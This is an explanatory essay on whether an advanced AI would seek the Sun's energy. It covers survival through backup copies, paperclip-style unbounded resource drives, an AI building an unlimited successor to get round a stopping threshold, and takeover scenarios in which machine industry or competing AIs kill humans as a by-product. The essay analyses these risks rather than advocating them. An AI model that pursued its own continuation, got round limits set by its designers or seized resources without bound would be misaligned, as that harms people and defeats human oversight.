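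Backup copies can reduce the risk of losing the AI while using very little energy. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, failures are independent, and the AI replaces lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all N copies in the same year is then 0.1^N. With twelve copies, the total risk over five billion years is about 0.5 percent. Even if each copy needs a gigawatt, all twelve would use about as much energy over that period as the Sun emits in five seconds. Fourteen copies would keep the risk over a trillion years to about 1 percent.

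Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that the number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically with time to leave some chance of surviving forever. They conclude that drastically cutting long-term risk need not take enormous resources. Copies could also keep the AI's goal from drifting. *AGI and lock in* argues that institutions based on advanced AI could faithfully pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

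The weak point is the assumption that the copies fail independently. An asteroid could destroy every copy on Earth at once, and all twelve could share a software fault. Sandberg and Armstrong expect dangers common to all the copies to matter most in practice. Moving copies far apart and building them to different designs would help with many of these dangers, but neither requires capturing a star's light. A growing rival is harder to protect against, because the energy the AI needs depends on how much the rival uses.

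A simple model shows when an agent would stop paying to reduce the remaining risk. Suppose that spending s gigawatts on safety gives a yearly risk of a/s, so twice the power halves the risk. Each year of survival is worth 1, and the discount rate is δ. A constant risk reduces the value of the future in the same way as a discount rate, so the two add together:

total value = 1 / (δ + a/s)

Let a be one in a million. The second and third columns of the table subtract nothing for energy use. The last column assumes that each gigawatt used reduces the year's value by a thousandth, and shows how many gigawatts give the highest total. All the figures are illustrative calculations.

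| Discount rate | Total value at 1 GW | Total value at the Sun's full output | Best spending if energy has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 99.99 | 100 | 0.3 GW |
| One in a million a year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 31 GW |
| Zero | 1,000,000 | 3.8×10^23 | 500 GW |

An agent with a discount rate of 1 percent gains almost nothing from the Sun, even if the energy is free, because it already expects to survive for longer than it cares about. For an agent with a discount rate of zero, each doubling of power doubles the expected lifetime, so the benefit never levels off, even though the risk falls by less each time.

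In this model, only cost limits how much energy a perfectly patient agent uses. If each gigawatt costs a fraction c of the year's value, the agent does best by using 1/(2c) gigawatts. It would want the Sun's entire output if c were below about 10^-18. Machines that built more collectors without help could make c very small, but it could still be much larger if taking the energy meant fighting someone for it, or if the agent cared about what it was destroying.

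The model leaves out dangers that no amount of energy can reduce. A fixed risk of this kind has the same effect as a discount rate. If the unavoidable risk were one in a million a year, even a perfectly patient agent would be in the same position as the agent in the table's middle row. An agent trying to last until a certain date also has much less reason to keep using energy, because its chance of success can't rise above 100 percent.

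### One million paperclips

The economist Gans gives a compact version of step 3 in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which models a world where the strong can take whatever they like from the weak without losing anything. An AI stronger than everyone else takes everything if it would still benefit from more resources once it had them all. If it stops benefiting before then, it leaves the rest.

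An AI with a limited goal could still keep needing more resources, according to a well-known argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that Gans summarises. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it makes more to be safe. If the goal is exactly one million, it can't make extras, but it can keep building computers to improve its checks, because it never becomes completely certain.

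The reasoning is sound for an agent that places no value on saving energy, but even a slight preference for saving it changes the result. Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its total is wrong, and each independent recount cuts that chance by 90%. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.0009, and the seventh by less than a billionth. If the AI valued the energy used in a recount at a billionth of the value of success, it would stop after six. More checks may also be useless, because a thousand computers with the same design flaw would all make the same mistake.

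Designers could instead tell the AI to stop once it is 99.9 percent sure that it will meet its target. Yudkowsky argues that this design isn't stable. In his essay on sunlight, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he points out that an AI that stops at a threshold might find it easiest to build a successor that doesn't. The successor would go far past the target, which still counts as meeting it. The design has this gap because a threshold removes the AI's reason to take the Sun without giving it a reason not to. A penalty on energy use would give it one, provided the penalty also applied to whatever the AI built.

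### One endless desire among many

An advanced AI might have many different goals instead of one. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this would make it harder to satisfy. People want only so much oxygen, but many of them would keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. If even one desire has no limit, the whole set can't be satisfied. An AI might meet all but one of its goals with a single nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the last one.

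If an AI simply adds up the values of its desires and using energy has no downside, even one weak desire can make it want more energy without limit. Suppose one desire is worth at most 1 and is fully met at one gigawatt, and another is worth a billionth of the logarithm of the energy used. The second is almost negligible, but its value always rises a little with more energy, so the AI always gains by using more.

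In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose training has left it with a hundred separate preferences. He says there is probably at least one that could always be satisfied a little better by spending "one more erg of energy" (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). Nobody knows how likely any one preference is to be like this. If the preferences are independent, the calculated chance that at least one is like this is 99.4 percent when each has a 5 percent chance, 63 percent when each has a 1 percent chance, and about 10 percent when each has a 0.1 percent chance. Preferences that come from the same training probably aren't independent, so these figures are rough.

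A desire can be endless without needing endless energy. Someone who wants to watch every sunrise will never finish, but they need a planet with a sky, not a second star. The same jumble of a hundred preferences that could include a desire for endless energy could also include a dislike of disturbing living things. That dislike would outweigh the desire for energy even if it were only slightly stronger than a billionth of a logarithm.

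An AI that values thinking itself is the clearest case of endless demand for energy. The number of bits it can erase is its energy divided by kT ln 2, so twice the energy allows twice as many erasures. At 3 K, one second of the Sun's output is enough for about 10^49 erasures, more than twice as many as the waste-store AI could make in five billion years on its gigawatt. Reversible computing would lower the energy needed, but the AI would then want more matter for memory. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more computing and storage. That assumption fits an AI built to do as much research as possible much better than one built to guard a waste store, which could run out of useful things to think about.

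## Would people and AI compete for energy on Earth first?

The computers that run AI already draw electricity from the same grids as homes and hospitals. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or the output of about 55 large power stations. This total includes electricity used for email, banking and streaming video as well as AI.

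The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres' share works out to about 1.7 percent. Their electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, and that of AI-focused centres grew by 50 percent. The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 TWh, with AI-focused centres accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

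Efficiency gains haven't stopped this growth. In recent years, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold per year. But people have also started using video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

### Who pays for the power?

More demand can push electricity prices up or down. Suppose a region's grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre that uses another 2 TWh a year without needing new equipment lowers that to 8.3 cents. If it needs $400 million a year of new lines and substations, and everyone shares the bill, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. If the data centre pays for the new equipment itself, other customers pay 8.3 cents.

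The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports the IEA's view that nobody has established a consistent link between data-centre growth and higher prices. Households can still pay more where companies need new infrastructure and utilities spread the cost across all customers. The IEA says policymakers ultimately decide how to divide these costs.

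Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported on 3 August that Texas governor Greg Abbott had ordered the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. ERCOT paused its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt data-centre permits too. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT's pause had ended.

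In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centres, with requests totalling over 474 gigawatts. The Texas grid's record peak is a little over 90 gigawatts. Much of this demand will probably never appear. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it left 302 gigawatts out of its first study and conditionally put 66 gigawatts in the top tier. Even that is nearly three quarters of the record peak. Governor Abbott told the utility commission to make data centres pay in full for the infrastructure they need and to keep those costs off household bills, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

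A second dispute concerns pollution. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects data centres' carbon emissions to rise by 70 percent by 2030, and that gas supplies about 60 percent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, while coal supplies about half in China. In November 2026, 14 Democrats in the US Congress joined Republicans to advance a bill that would speed up data centres and fossil-fuel projects by limiting environmental reviews, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. Data centres' share of emissions is still small, at about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total in 2035 in the IEA's earlier projections.

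Companies choose where to build data centers, utilities set the charges, and governments grant or refuse permits. The AI systems don't bid for electricity or decide whether it comes from coal. The competition is between people who want AI services or the profits from selling them and people who want low bills and clean air. Laws and prices can settle many of these disputes, though not always fairly.

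### An industry that builds itself

AI systems could one day run the mines, factories and power stations themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe how this could happen in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories build more robots and more factories. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

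The second stage matters most here. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if AI did all the thinking, robots and factories using today's physical technology could double in number about once a year. This is a forecast, since nobody has built such an industry. Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly, at 17 percent a year, which doubles it every 4.4 years.

Physical bottlenecks explain part of the difference. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027, and buyers are competing for gas turbines. TechRadar reports that new transmission lines can take three to five times as long as renewable power projects, which take one to five years. Automated factories could make more turbines and memory chips, but they would still need planning permission. While governments control that permission, an industry will probably grow more slowly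 than its machines allow.

### Solar panels and crops

If such an industry ran on sunlight, it would need land. In *The Limits to AIs*, written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi argues that machines could crowd people out without attacking them. He bases this on the competitive exclusion principle from ecology, which says that two species can't live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. In 1934, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of Paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out.

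The principle applies to things that people or nature copy, that differ from one another, and that spread at different rates, whether or not they want anything. Bardi argues that AI models qualify, because developers build on the ones that do well and discard the rest. People do most of the choosing for now, but he expects their influence to shrink as AI systems produce more of their own training data and judge one another's work. The shared resource would be sunlight on land, which people use to grow food and machines would use to make electricity. Bardi says humans risk being "paneled out", meaning that they would lose this land to solar panels.

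Powering today's data centres with solar panels would take very little land. Bardi puts the sunlight available at the best sites at about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Panels that turn 20 percent of it into electricity would yield 40 watts per square metre. Supplying the data centres' 55 gigawatts would take about 1,400 square kilometres of panels, slightly less than the area of Greater London. Supplying all the energy humanity uses would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. These figures assume the panels sit edge to edge. Solar farms leave gaps between rows and need several times as much land, but the Sahara alone covers about nine million square kilometres.

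Bardi expects machines to take over only part of the planet. He compares the boundary between machines and people to a treeline, the height on a mountain above which trees give way to grass. Panels work poorly in wet tropical forests, under persistent cloud and at high latitudes, and he estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Panels and computers also need minerals, which are limited, so AIs would build them where sunlight is strongest, first in deserts and later mostly in orbit. People could keep the temperate and polar regions. They would still lose a lot, because the machines would have mined most of the remaining minerals, and Bardi thinks a smaller human population might have to return to farming with little modern technology.

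The treeline protects people only if the machines' demand levels off or moves elsewhere. Panels covering the whole Sahara would supply about 18 times the world's present energy use. All ice-free land is about 14 times the size of the Sahara, so an industry that doubled every year would need all of it less than four years after filling the desert. It would run out of land even sooner because most of the extra land gets less sun. Bardi himself says machines could use the poorer land too. A shortage of minerals might stop them, but silicon and aluminium, the main materials he lists for panels, are among the most common elements in Earth's crust. Scarcer metals in the chips, such as gallium, would be a tighter limit.

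Markets wouldn't necessarily keep land in farming either. Suppose a hectare of solar farm produces 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, which sell for $30,000 at $30 each. A hectare of wheat that yields four tonnes at $200 a tonne earns $800. The prices are illustrative and the earnings are before costs, but the gap shows why a landowner might switch. Panels haven't replaced wheat everywhere because buyers want only so much electricity at a given time and place, and its price falls when there is too much. A growing machine industry could remove that limit by buying whatever the panels produced.

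Food prices would then rise until some farmers could earn as much as the solar farms. Hungry people with money can outbid almost any other user of land. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so at the prices above, the land that feeds one person could earn $6,000 a year as a solar farm. Someone with a share of the machines' profits might easily pay that, but someone who had lost their job to the machines and owned none of them might not be able to.

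### When waste heat becomes the limit

An industry could avoid competing for land by using nuclear fusion, if engineers can make it work. The industry would still have to get rid of its waste heat. Earth loses heat to space only by radiating it, and the planet must get warmer to radiate more.

An extra 1.7×10^15 watts would equal 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Dividing it by Earth's surface area gives the average heating:

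1.7×10^15 W / 5.1×10^14 m² ≈ 3.3 W/m²

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a similar effect, reducing the heat that escapes to space by a little under 4 watts per square metre. Climate scientists' best estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. By the same ratio, 3.3 watts would warm it by about 2.5°C. Humanity's energy use is only 0.04 watts per square metre, so greenhouse gases contribute far more to warming today than waste heat does.

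Steady growth could change that. The table shows the calculated time for an industry to reach 1.7×10^15 watts, starting either from today's total energy use or from that of data centres alone.

| Growth | Starting from world energy use (2×10^13 W) | Starting from data centres (5.5×10^10 W) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 224 years | 522 years |
| 17 percent a year | 28 years | 66 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.4 years | 15 years |

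Data centres use less than a three-hundredth of the world's energy, but if their use doubled every year, this small start would delay the heat problem by less than nine years. The growth rate matters much more than the starting size. Nobody knows whether an industry could keep doubling every year for that long.

Even slow growth eventually reaches the limit. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, modelled Earth-like planets whose inhabitants use about 1 percent more energy each year. It found that the planets could lose the conditions for life, including liquid water, within about 1,000 years of the start of this growth. Simple arithmetic shows that at 1 percent annual growth, humanity's energy use would reach 1.7×10^15 watts after about 450 years. After 1,000 years, it would be more than twice the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

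How much electricity heats the planet depends on its source. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would release 2.5 watts of heat for each watt it supplied, counting the heat from using the electricity. Power beamed to the ground from collectors in space would add a little over one watt of heat for each useful watt, because some would be lost at the receiver. In both cases, all the heat would be new to Earth's surface.

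Panels on the ground use sunlight that would have reached Earth anyway. Over dark forest, they absorb about as much light as the trees did, so they add little heat. Over bright desert, they add more. If the sand reflects 35 percent of the light and the panels reflect 10 percent, then for every 100 watts of sunlight, the panels absorb an extra 25 watts and supply 20 as electricity. They add 1.25 watts of heat per useful watt, about the same as beaming power from space. The deserts where Bardi expects machines to build are therefore among the places where panels heat the planet most. The owners could offset this by making other ground more reflective.

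Ground panels also can't collect more sunlight than reaches them, a limit that fusion and beamed power don't have. At 40 watts per square metre, panels would have to cover about a third of all ice-free land to generate 1.7×10^15 watts. Fusion plants could generate that much or more on a small fraction of the land.

### How industry could kill people as a by-product

Warming of 2.5°C would do great harm, but it wouldn't end humanity. Three more doublings would raise the added heat to about 27 watts per square metre. If the ratio used above still held, the planet would eventually warm by around 20°C, enough to destroy most farming. This is only a rough estimate, because climate models aren't reliable that far outside normal conditions.

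The oceans would delay the warming only briefly. Heating the top 100 metres of the oceans by 1°C takes about 1.5×10^23 joules. An industry releasing 1.7×10^15 watts would release that much heat in just under three years. After its output doubled three more times, it would take about four months.

Pollution and hunger could kill people sooner. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes several ways that AI could lead to the death of nearly all humans. In one, nobody intends to kill people. Businesses first use AI for correspondence, then robots become common, and some countries give them legal rights. Robots take over nearly all paid work and come to outnumber people as customers and voters. Most people no longer have an income or much political power.

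Landowners in more and more regions then find that they earn more from solar panels and other machine infrastructure than from crops. Food runs short, and toxic pollution spreads because it doesn't affect machines. Most of the remaining people die of starvation or other effects of the machine economy within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as a possibility to prevent, not a prediction. The economic part is plausible if machines can pay for land and people can't. The political part requires many decisions that people could refuse to make. Governments would have to let robots own property and vote, fail to share the profits with people, and leave farmland unprotected while food ran out. In the scenario, machines intentionally kill violent protesters as pests, but starvation causes most of the deaths and would do so even if nobody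 fought.

Others disagree about which physical danger would come first. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would freeze life on Earth by wrapping the Sun in a Dyson sphere or tearing it apart. In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate as a by-product. He considers this "much more important than the dyson sphere" and easier to believe.

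The growth figures support him on timing. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would reach 1.7×10^15 watts in 6.4 years, and would need almost 38 more years to use the Sun's entire output. If it stayed on Earth, its heat would endanger people decades before it took their sunlight. If it moved into space early enough, it might take their sunlight without overheating them first.

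Christiano thinks an AI with no rivals would lose very little by going slowly enough to keep Earth livable. He worries more about several powerful AIs fighting one another. In a race, an AI that developed a few days faster could end up with a much larger share of all resources, even though the extra speed would add almost nothing to the total. He calls this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI in that position might ruin the climate to avoid losing, even if a working climate would be very valuable to it later.

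### Would machines keep Earth cool?

The scientist James Lovelock expected machines to protect the climate for their own sake. He helped develop the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings act together to keep Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that electronic beings far more intelligent than people will take over as the planet's leading form of life.

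The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Lovelock thinks Earth would already be much hotter if plants and other living things hadn't helped to cool it. Electronics can work at temperatures that would kill any animal, but he argues that a planet covered in water becomes hot and corrosive once its surface reaches about 50°C, and that machines couldn't last there either. He concludes that they would want to join people and other living things in keeping the planet cool.

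His argument gives a long-lived AI that plans to stay on Earth a selfish reason to limit its waste heat. It also gives the AI a reason to leave forests and plankton alone, because they regulate the climate and don't need a factory to replace them. That might be very useful to an AI that had to guard a nuclear waste store for 100,000 years.

A temperature that suits machines could still be far too high for people. Earth's average surface temperature is about 15°C, so reaching Lovelock's limit would take 35°C of warming. At the ratio of heat to warming used for carbon dioxide, that would require about 45 watts of extra heat per square metre. A simpler calculation, which leaves out effects such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, gives about 140 watts. An industry that doubled every year would go from 3.3 watts per square metre to one of those levels in about four to five years. If machines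 acted only when their own equipment was in danger, most farming would already have failed.

Many separate owners might not stop even then. Someone who ran 1 percent of the industry would keep all the benefit of an extra power station but suffer only about 1 percent of the damage from its heat. People face the same problem with carbon dioxide emissions. A single AI that ran the whole industry would bear all the damage to its machines, so Lovelock's reasoning applies much better to it than to many competing owners.

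Machines could also cool the planet without keeping it livable for people. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. A sunshade in space could offset 3.3 watts of waste heat per square metre by blocking 1.4 percent of sunlight, and most plants would survive that loss. Offsetting 140 watts would require blocking nearly 60 percent. This would keep the planet as cool as Lovelock thought the machines needed, but many crops would get too little light to grow.

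## How could a star's light be captured, and what would that do to Earth?

An industry that moved into space could radiate its waste heat away from Earth and keep growing. To capture anything close to the Sun's full output, it would have to surround the Sun with collectors. Any harm to people would depend on where the collectors were and where they sent their heat.

### Shells and swarms

The astronomer Jason Wright explains in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) why a Dyson sphere wouldn't work as one solid shell around a star, the form often shown in films and novels. The gravitational pulls from all sides of a uniform shell cancel, as does the pressure of the starlight, so nothing keeps the shell centred on the star. A small tug from a planet would set the shell drifting, and it would eventually hit the star unless thrusters kept correcting its position.

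The shell would also buckle. A planet stays up because it is moving sideways fast enough to keep missing the Sun, but a solid shell can't orbit like this. Spinning it would support the equator and leave the poles unsupported, so the material would have to be stiff enough to resist the Sun's gravity:

required stiffness ≈ G × (Sun's mass) × (density of the shell) / (thickness of the shell)

G is the gravitational constant. A shell ten metres thick and as dense as water would need to be about a billion times as stiff as carbyne, a form of carbon that is the strongest material known. Wright calculates that even a shell 100 kilometres thick, with a tenth of the density of water, would buckle under its own gravity, and it would weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun.

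McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found one case in which a rigid shell could stay centred, around the lighter of two bodies that orbit each other. The Sun has no heavier companion, and McInnes did not account for the strength of materials.

Wright recounts that Dyson, replying to letters about his 1960 paper, said he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on separate orbits, not a solid shell. Each collector's orbit keeps it from falling into the star, as a planet's does, so ordinary materials are strong enough. Builders can also add collectors one at a time, and each can start supplying power immediately.

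The main danger to a swarm is collisions. To catch light leaving the Sun in every direction, the collectors need orbits tilted at every angle, and those orbits cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that the time before a typical collector is hit is roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. In a complete, unguided swarm at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, that time is about two months. Fragments from the first crashes would cause more crashes, which could grind down the whole swarm in little more than two days.

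Those figures assume randomly arranged orbits. Careful builders would start with orbits that don't cross, but the orbits wouldn't stay that way. In *Dust to Dust* (2026), Lacki estimates that a planet like Jupiter could stretch a tilted, circular orbit at Earth's distance into a long ellipse and back in about 150,000 years. Sunlight also pushes collectors off course. An AI that wanted to use a swarm for billions of years would have to keep steering and repairing it.

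Very light collectors could avoid some of this. If a collector weighs about 0.8 grams per square metre, roughly as much as the thinnest gold leaf, the push of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity and the collector can hover without orbiting. McInnes (2026) shows in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* that some reflectors held up by light can keep their position without steering. Lacki warns that they could still lose their balance as their surfaces age.

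### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how to power probes to other galaxies. It proposes dismantling Mercury and turning it into mirrors, which would orbit at about Mercury's present distance from the Sun and focus light onto heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of a complete sphere around the Sun at that distance, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

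In a talk about the plan, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, and said it would be more daring to count on super-materials that made that unnecessary.

The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up rock, launch it and make it into collectors, which beam back power for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. They also assume that half the material becomes collectors and that it takes five years to process it and put it in orbit.

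Those figures are enough to work out how fast the swarm could grow (arithmetic):

sunlight on 1 km² at Mercury's distance ≈ 9×10^9 W

usable power = 1/3 of that ≈ 3×10^9 W

power for lifting = 1/10 of that ≈ 3×10^8 W

material lifted ≈ 33 kg per second, or about 10^9 kg per year

new collectors ≈ 135 km² per year

Each square kilometre of collectors provides enough power to make about 135 more square kilometres every year, after a five-year wait. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

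A simplified calculation that treats Mercury's gravity as constant gives about 36 years under the same assumptions. The table shows how that result changes if the industry works less well.

| Assumption | Time to dismantle Mercury (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's figures | 36 years |
| One tenth as much material lifted for the same power | 59 years |
| 50 years to process material instead of five | 240 years |
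| Both changes | 360 years |

Making the process ten times worse in two ways multiplies the time by only ten. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings. If the area grew by 17 percent a year, as data centres' electricity use did in 2025, those doublings would take about 240 years. Even a very slow start would hardly matter to an AI with plans lasting millions of years.

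But the plan would fail if the collectors couldn't help build more collectors. A factory that made one square kilometre a day and never expanded would need about 115 trillion years to finish, longer than the longest-lived stars will shine.

### Energy, heat and machines that copy themselves

The Sun provides easily enough energy to dismantle Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg put the planet's gravitational binding energy, the least energy needed to pull all its matter apart, at 1.8×10^30 joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 80 minutes. Given the losses they assume, a finished swarm could supply the same amount in about 40 hours.

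Getting rid of the heat would be much harder. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, for every joule used to lift material, nine more go to breaking chemical bonds, processing the rock and inefficiency. If only a tenth of those nine joules ended up as heat on Mercury and the work took four years, the planet's surface would have to reach about 7,400 K to radiate the heat away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Keeping it at 1,000 K would stretch the work to about 12,000 years (arithmetic). Machines could speed this up by processing nearly all the rock in orbit, or by launching it while it was still hot. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core but don't include a limit on heat in their schedule.

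The most important undemonstrated part is an industry that can copy itself. It would have to turn raw rock into mining machines, furnaces, electronics and launchers, and then make the factories that produce them, without supplies from Earth. To argue that this is possible, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Living cells copy themselves, so the first assumption makes self-copying machines plausible. We can't infer from it when anyone could build one, or whether it could make computer chips from Mercury's rock.

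Armstrong and Sandberg cite two paper designs from 1980, one by NASA for a self-copying factory on the Moon and another for a space probe that would take 500 years to copy itself. If the swarm's collecting area doubled only once every 500 years, the swarm would take about 28,000 years to complete.

The plan also needs machines to beam power accurately across millions of kilometres and to prevent collisions. A full swarm would contain about 42 quadrillion collectors of one square kilometre each, while satellite operators today have to steer only thousands of satellites.

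Companies are beginning to put AI computers in orbit, though on a far smaller scale. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip. That same month, Google announced plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

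If SpaceX launched all one million satellites and each used 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as the International Space Station, they would use 100 gigawatts. That is about twice as much power as today's data centres use, but the Sun's output is more than 10¹⁵ times greater. It is more than 10²³ times the power of a single one-kilowatt chip. These projects also depend on factories and rockets on Earth, so launching more satellites wouldn't produce the self-sustaining growth that the Mercury plan needs.

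### One layer or several?

Some designs would use the Sun's energy mainly for computing. A Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of Dyson spheres one inside another. The innermost computers would run on sunlight, and each outer layer would run on waste heat from the layer inside it.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds little or no advantage in nesting Dyson spheres for computing, because a well-designed single layer can extract in one step the energy that several layers would extract in stages. The paper also finds that small, hot spheres generally make the best use of a limited amount of material.

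A builder short of material would have a good reason to put its collectors close to the Sun, between the Sun and Earth, even though cold computers need less energy to erase each bit. Halving a computer's temperature allows twice as many erasures per joule, but it requires 16 times the radiating area, because the heat a surface can radiate is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature.

### Earth in the shade

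Collectors inside Earth's orbit would dim Earth's sunlight by about the fraction of the sphere around the Sun that they covered. Because the swarm would grow exponentially, people on Earth might notice little until near the end. At the growth rate in the Mercury calculation, the swarm would cover 1 percent of the sphere less than five years before completion and half of it about eight months before.

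Soares expects a Dyson sphere to freeze life on Earth. Darkness would kill plants, but the temperature would depend on what happened to the energy. If all of it were used within the swarm and the heat radiated evenly in every direction, Earth would receive as many watts as it does now, nearly all as infrared. The outside of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would be about 630 K, and less than a ten-billionth of its radiation would be visible light.

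If Earth absorbed all this infrared, its average temperature would be about 5°C by the simplest calculation, which ignores the greenhouse effect. That is colder than today's 15°C but wouldn't freeze the whole planet. If the swarm sent a third of its energy out of the solar system, for example in laser beams, the average would fall to about −22°C. Photosynthesis would stop in either case.

If the swarm left a gap for sunlight, Earth would not go dark, but it would overheat unless the swarm controlled its waste heat, because Earth would receive the swarm's infrared as well as its normal sunlight. The table gives the calculated extra heat per square metre of Earth's surface, assuming the swarm radiated evenly and Earth absorbed all the infrared that reached it.

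| Share of the sphere covered | Time before completion | Sunlight left if there is no gap | Extra heat if there is a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4.7 years | 99 percent | 3.4 W/m² |
| 10 percent | 2.3 years | 90 percent | 34 W/m² |
| 50 percent | 8 months | 50 percent | 170 W/m² |
| 100 percent | none | none | 340 W/m² |

If the swarm covered only 1 percent of the sphere, the extra heat would eventually warm Earth by roughly 2.5°C. A complete swarm would add more heat than Earth now absorbs from the Sun, warming the planet by over 60°C even without the further warming from extra water vapour. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is therefore right that the infrared would cook Earth unless something aimed it elsewhere.

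One way to aim the heat away from Earth is to use flat radiators, which give off most of their heat from their two faces and almost none from their edges. Each collector could keep its radiator edge-on to Earth. To cut the heat reaching Earth to 1 percent of the amount in the table, the radiator would have to stay within about 0.3 degrees of exactly edge-on (arithmetic). Other hot parts of the collector would need shielding too.

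### Collectors beyond Earth

Collectors placed farther from the Sun than Earth would not shade the planet, but their inner faces would radiate heat back towards it. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that a complete sphere of solar panels outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

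Peters suggests a partial swarm of solar panels 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. It would use 1.3×10^23 kilograms of silicon, turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity, and warm Earth by less than 3°C. According to pv magazine, the panels would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance and have a black outer layer to help them shed heat.

The swarm's effect on Earth's temperature depends heavily on which way the panels radiate heat. If they radiated equally from both sides, the same swarm would warm Earth by roughly 8°C, before any effects that amplify the warming (arithmetic). Peters says Earth would need a temperature control system even if the collectors were outside Earth's orbit.

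This arrangement would also use the panels poorly. Sunlight at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun is about one-thirtieth as strong as at Mercury's. Peters's swarm would need almost seven times the area of Armstrong and Sandberg's complete swarm and would supply about an eighth as much power. An AI that cared only about getting the most power from its material would build closer to the Sun.

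### How big must the gap be?

If the Sun were a single point of light, a collector at Mercury's distance could shade Earth only by crossing the very narrow cone of light between the Sun and Earth. In a full sphere of collectors at that distance, a gap just wide enough to light the whole Earth would take up about 5×10^-10 of the surface, which is also the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives. A permanent band left open all the way around the sphere, to light Earth throughout its orbit, would take up about 4×10^-5 of the surface.

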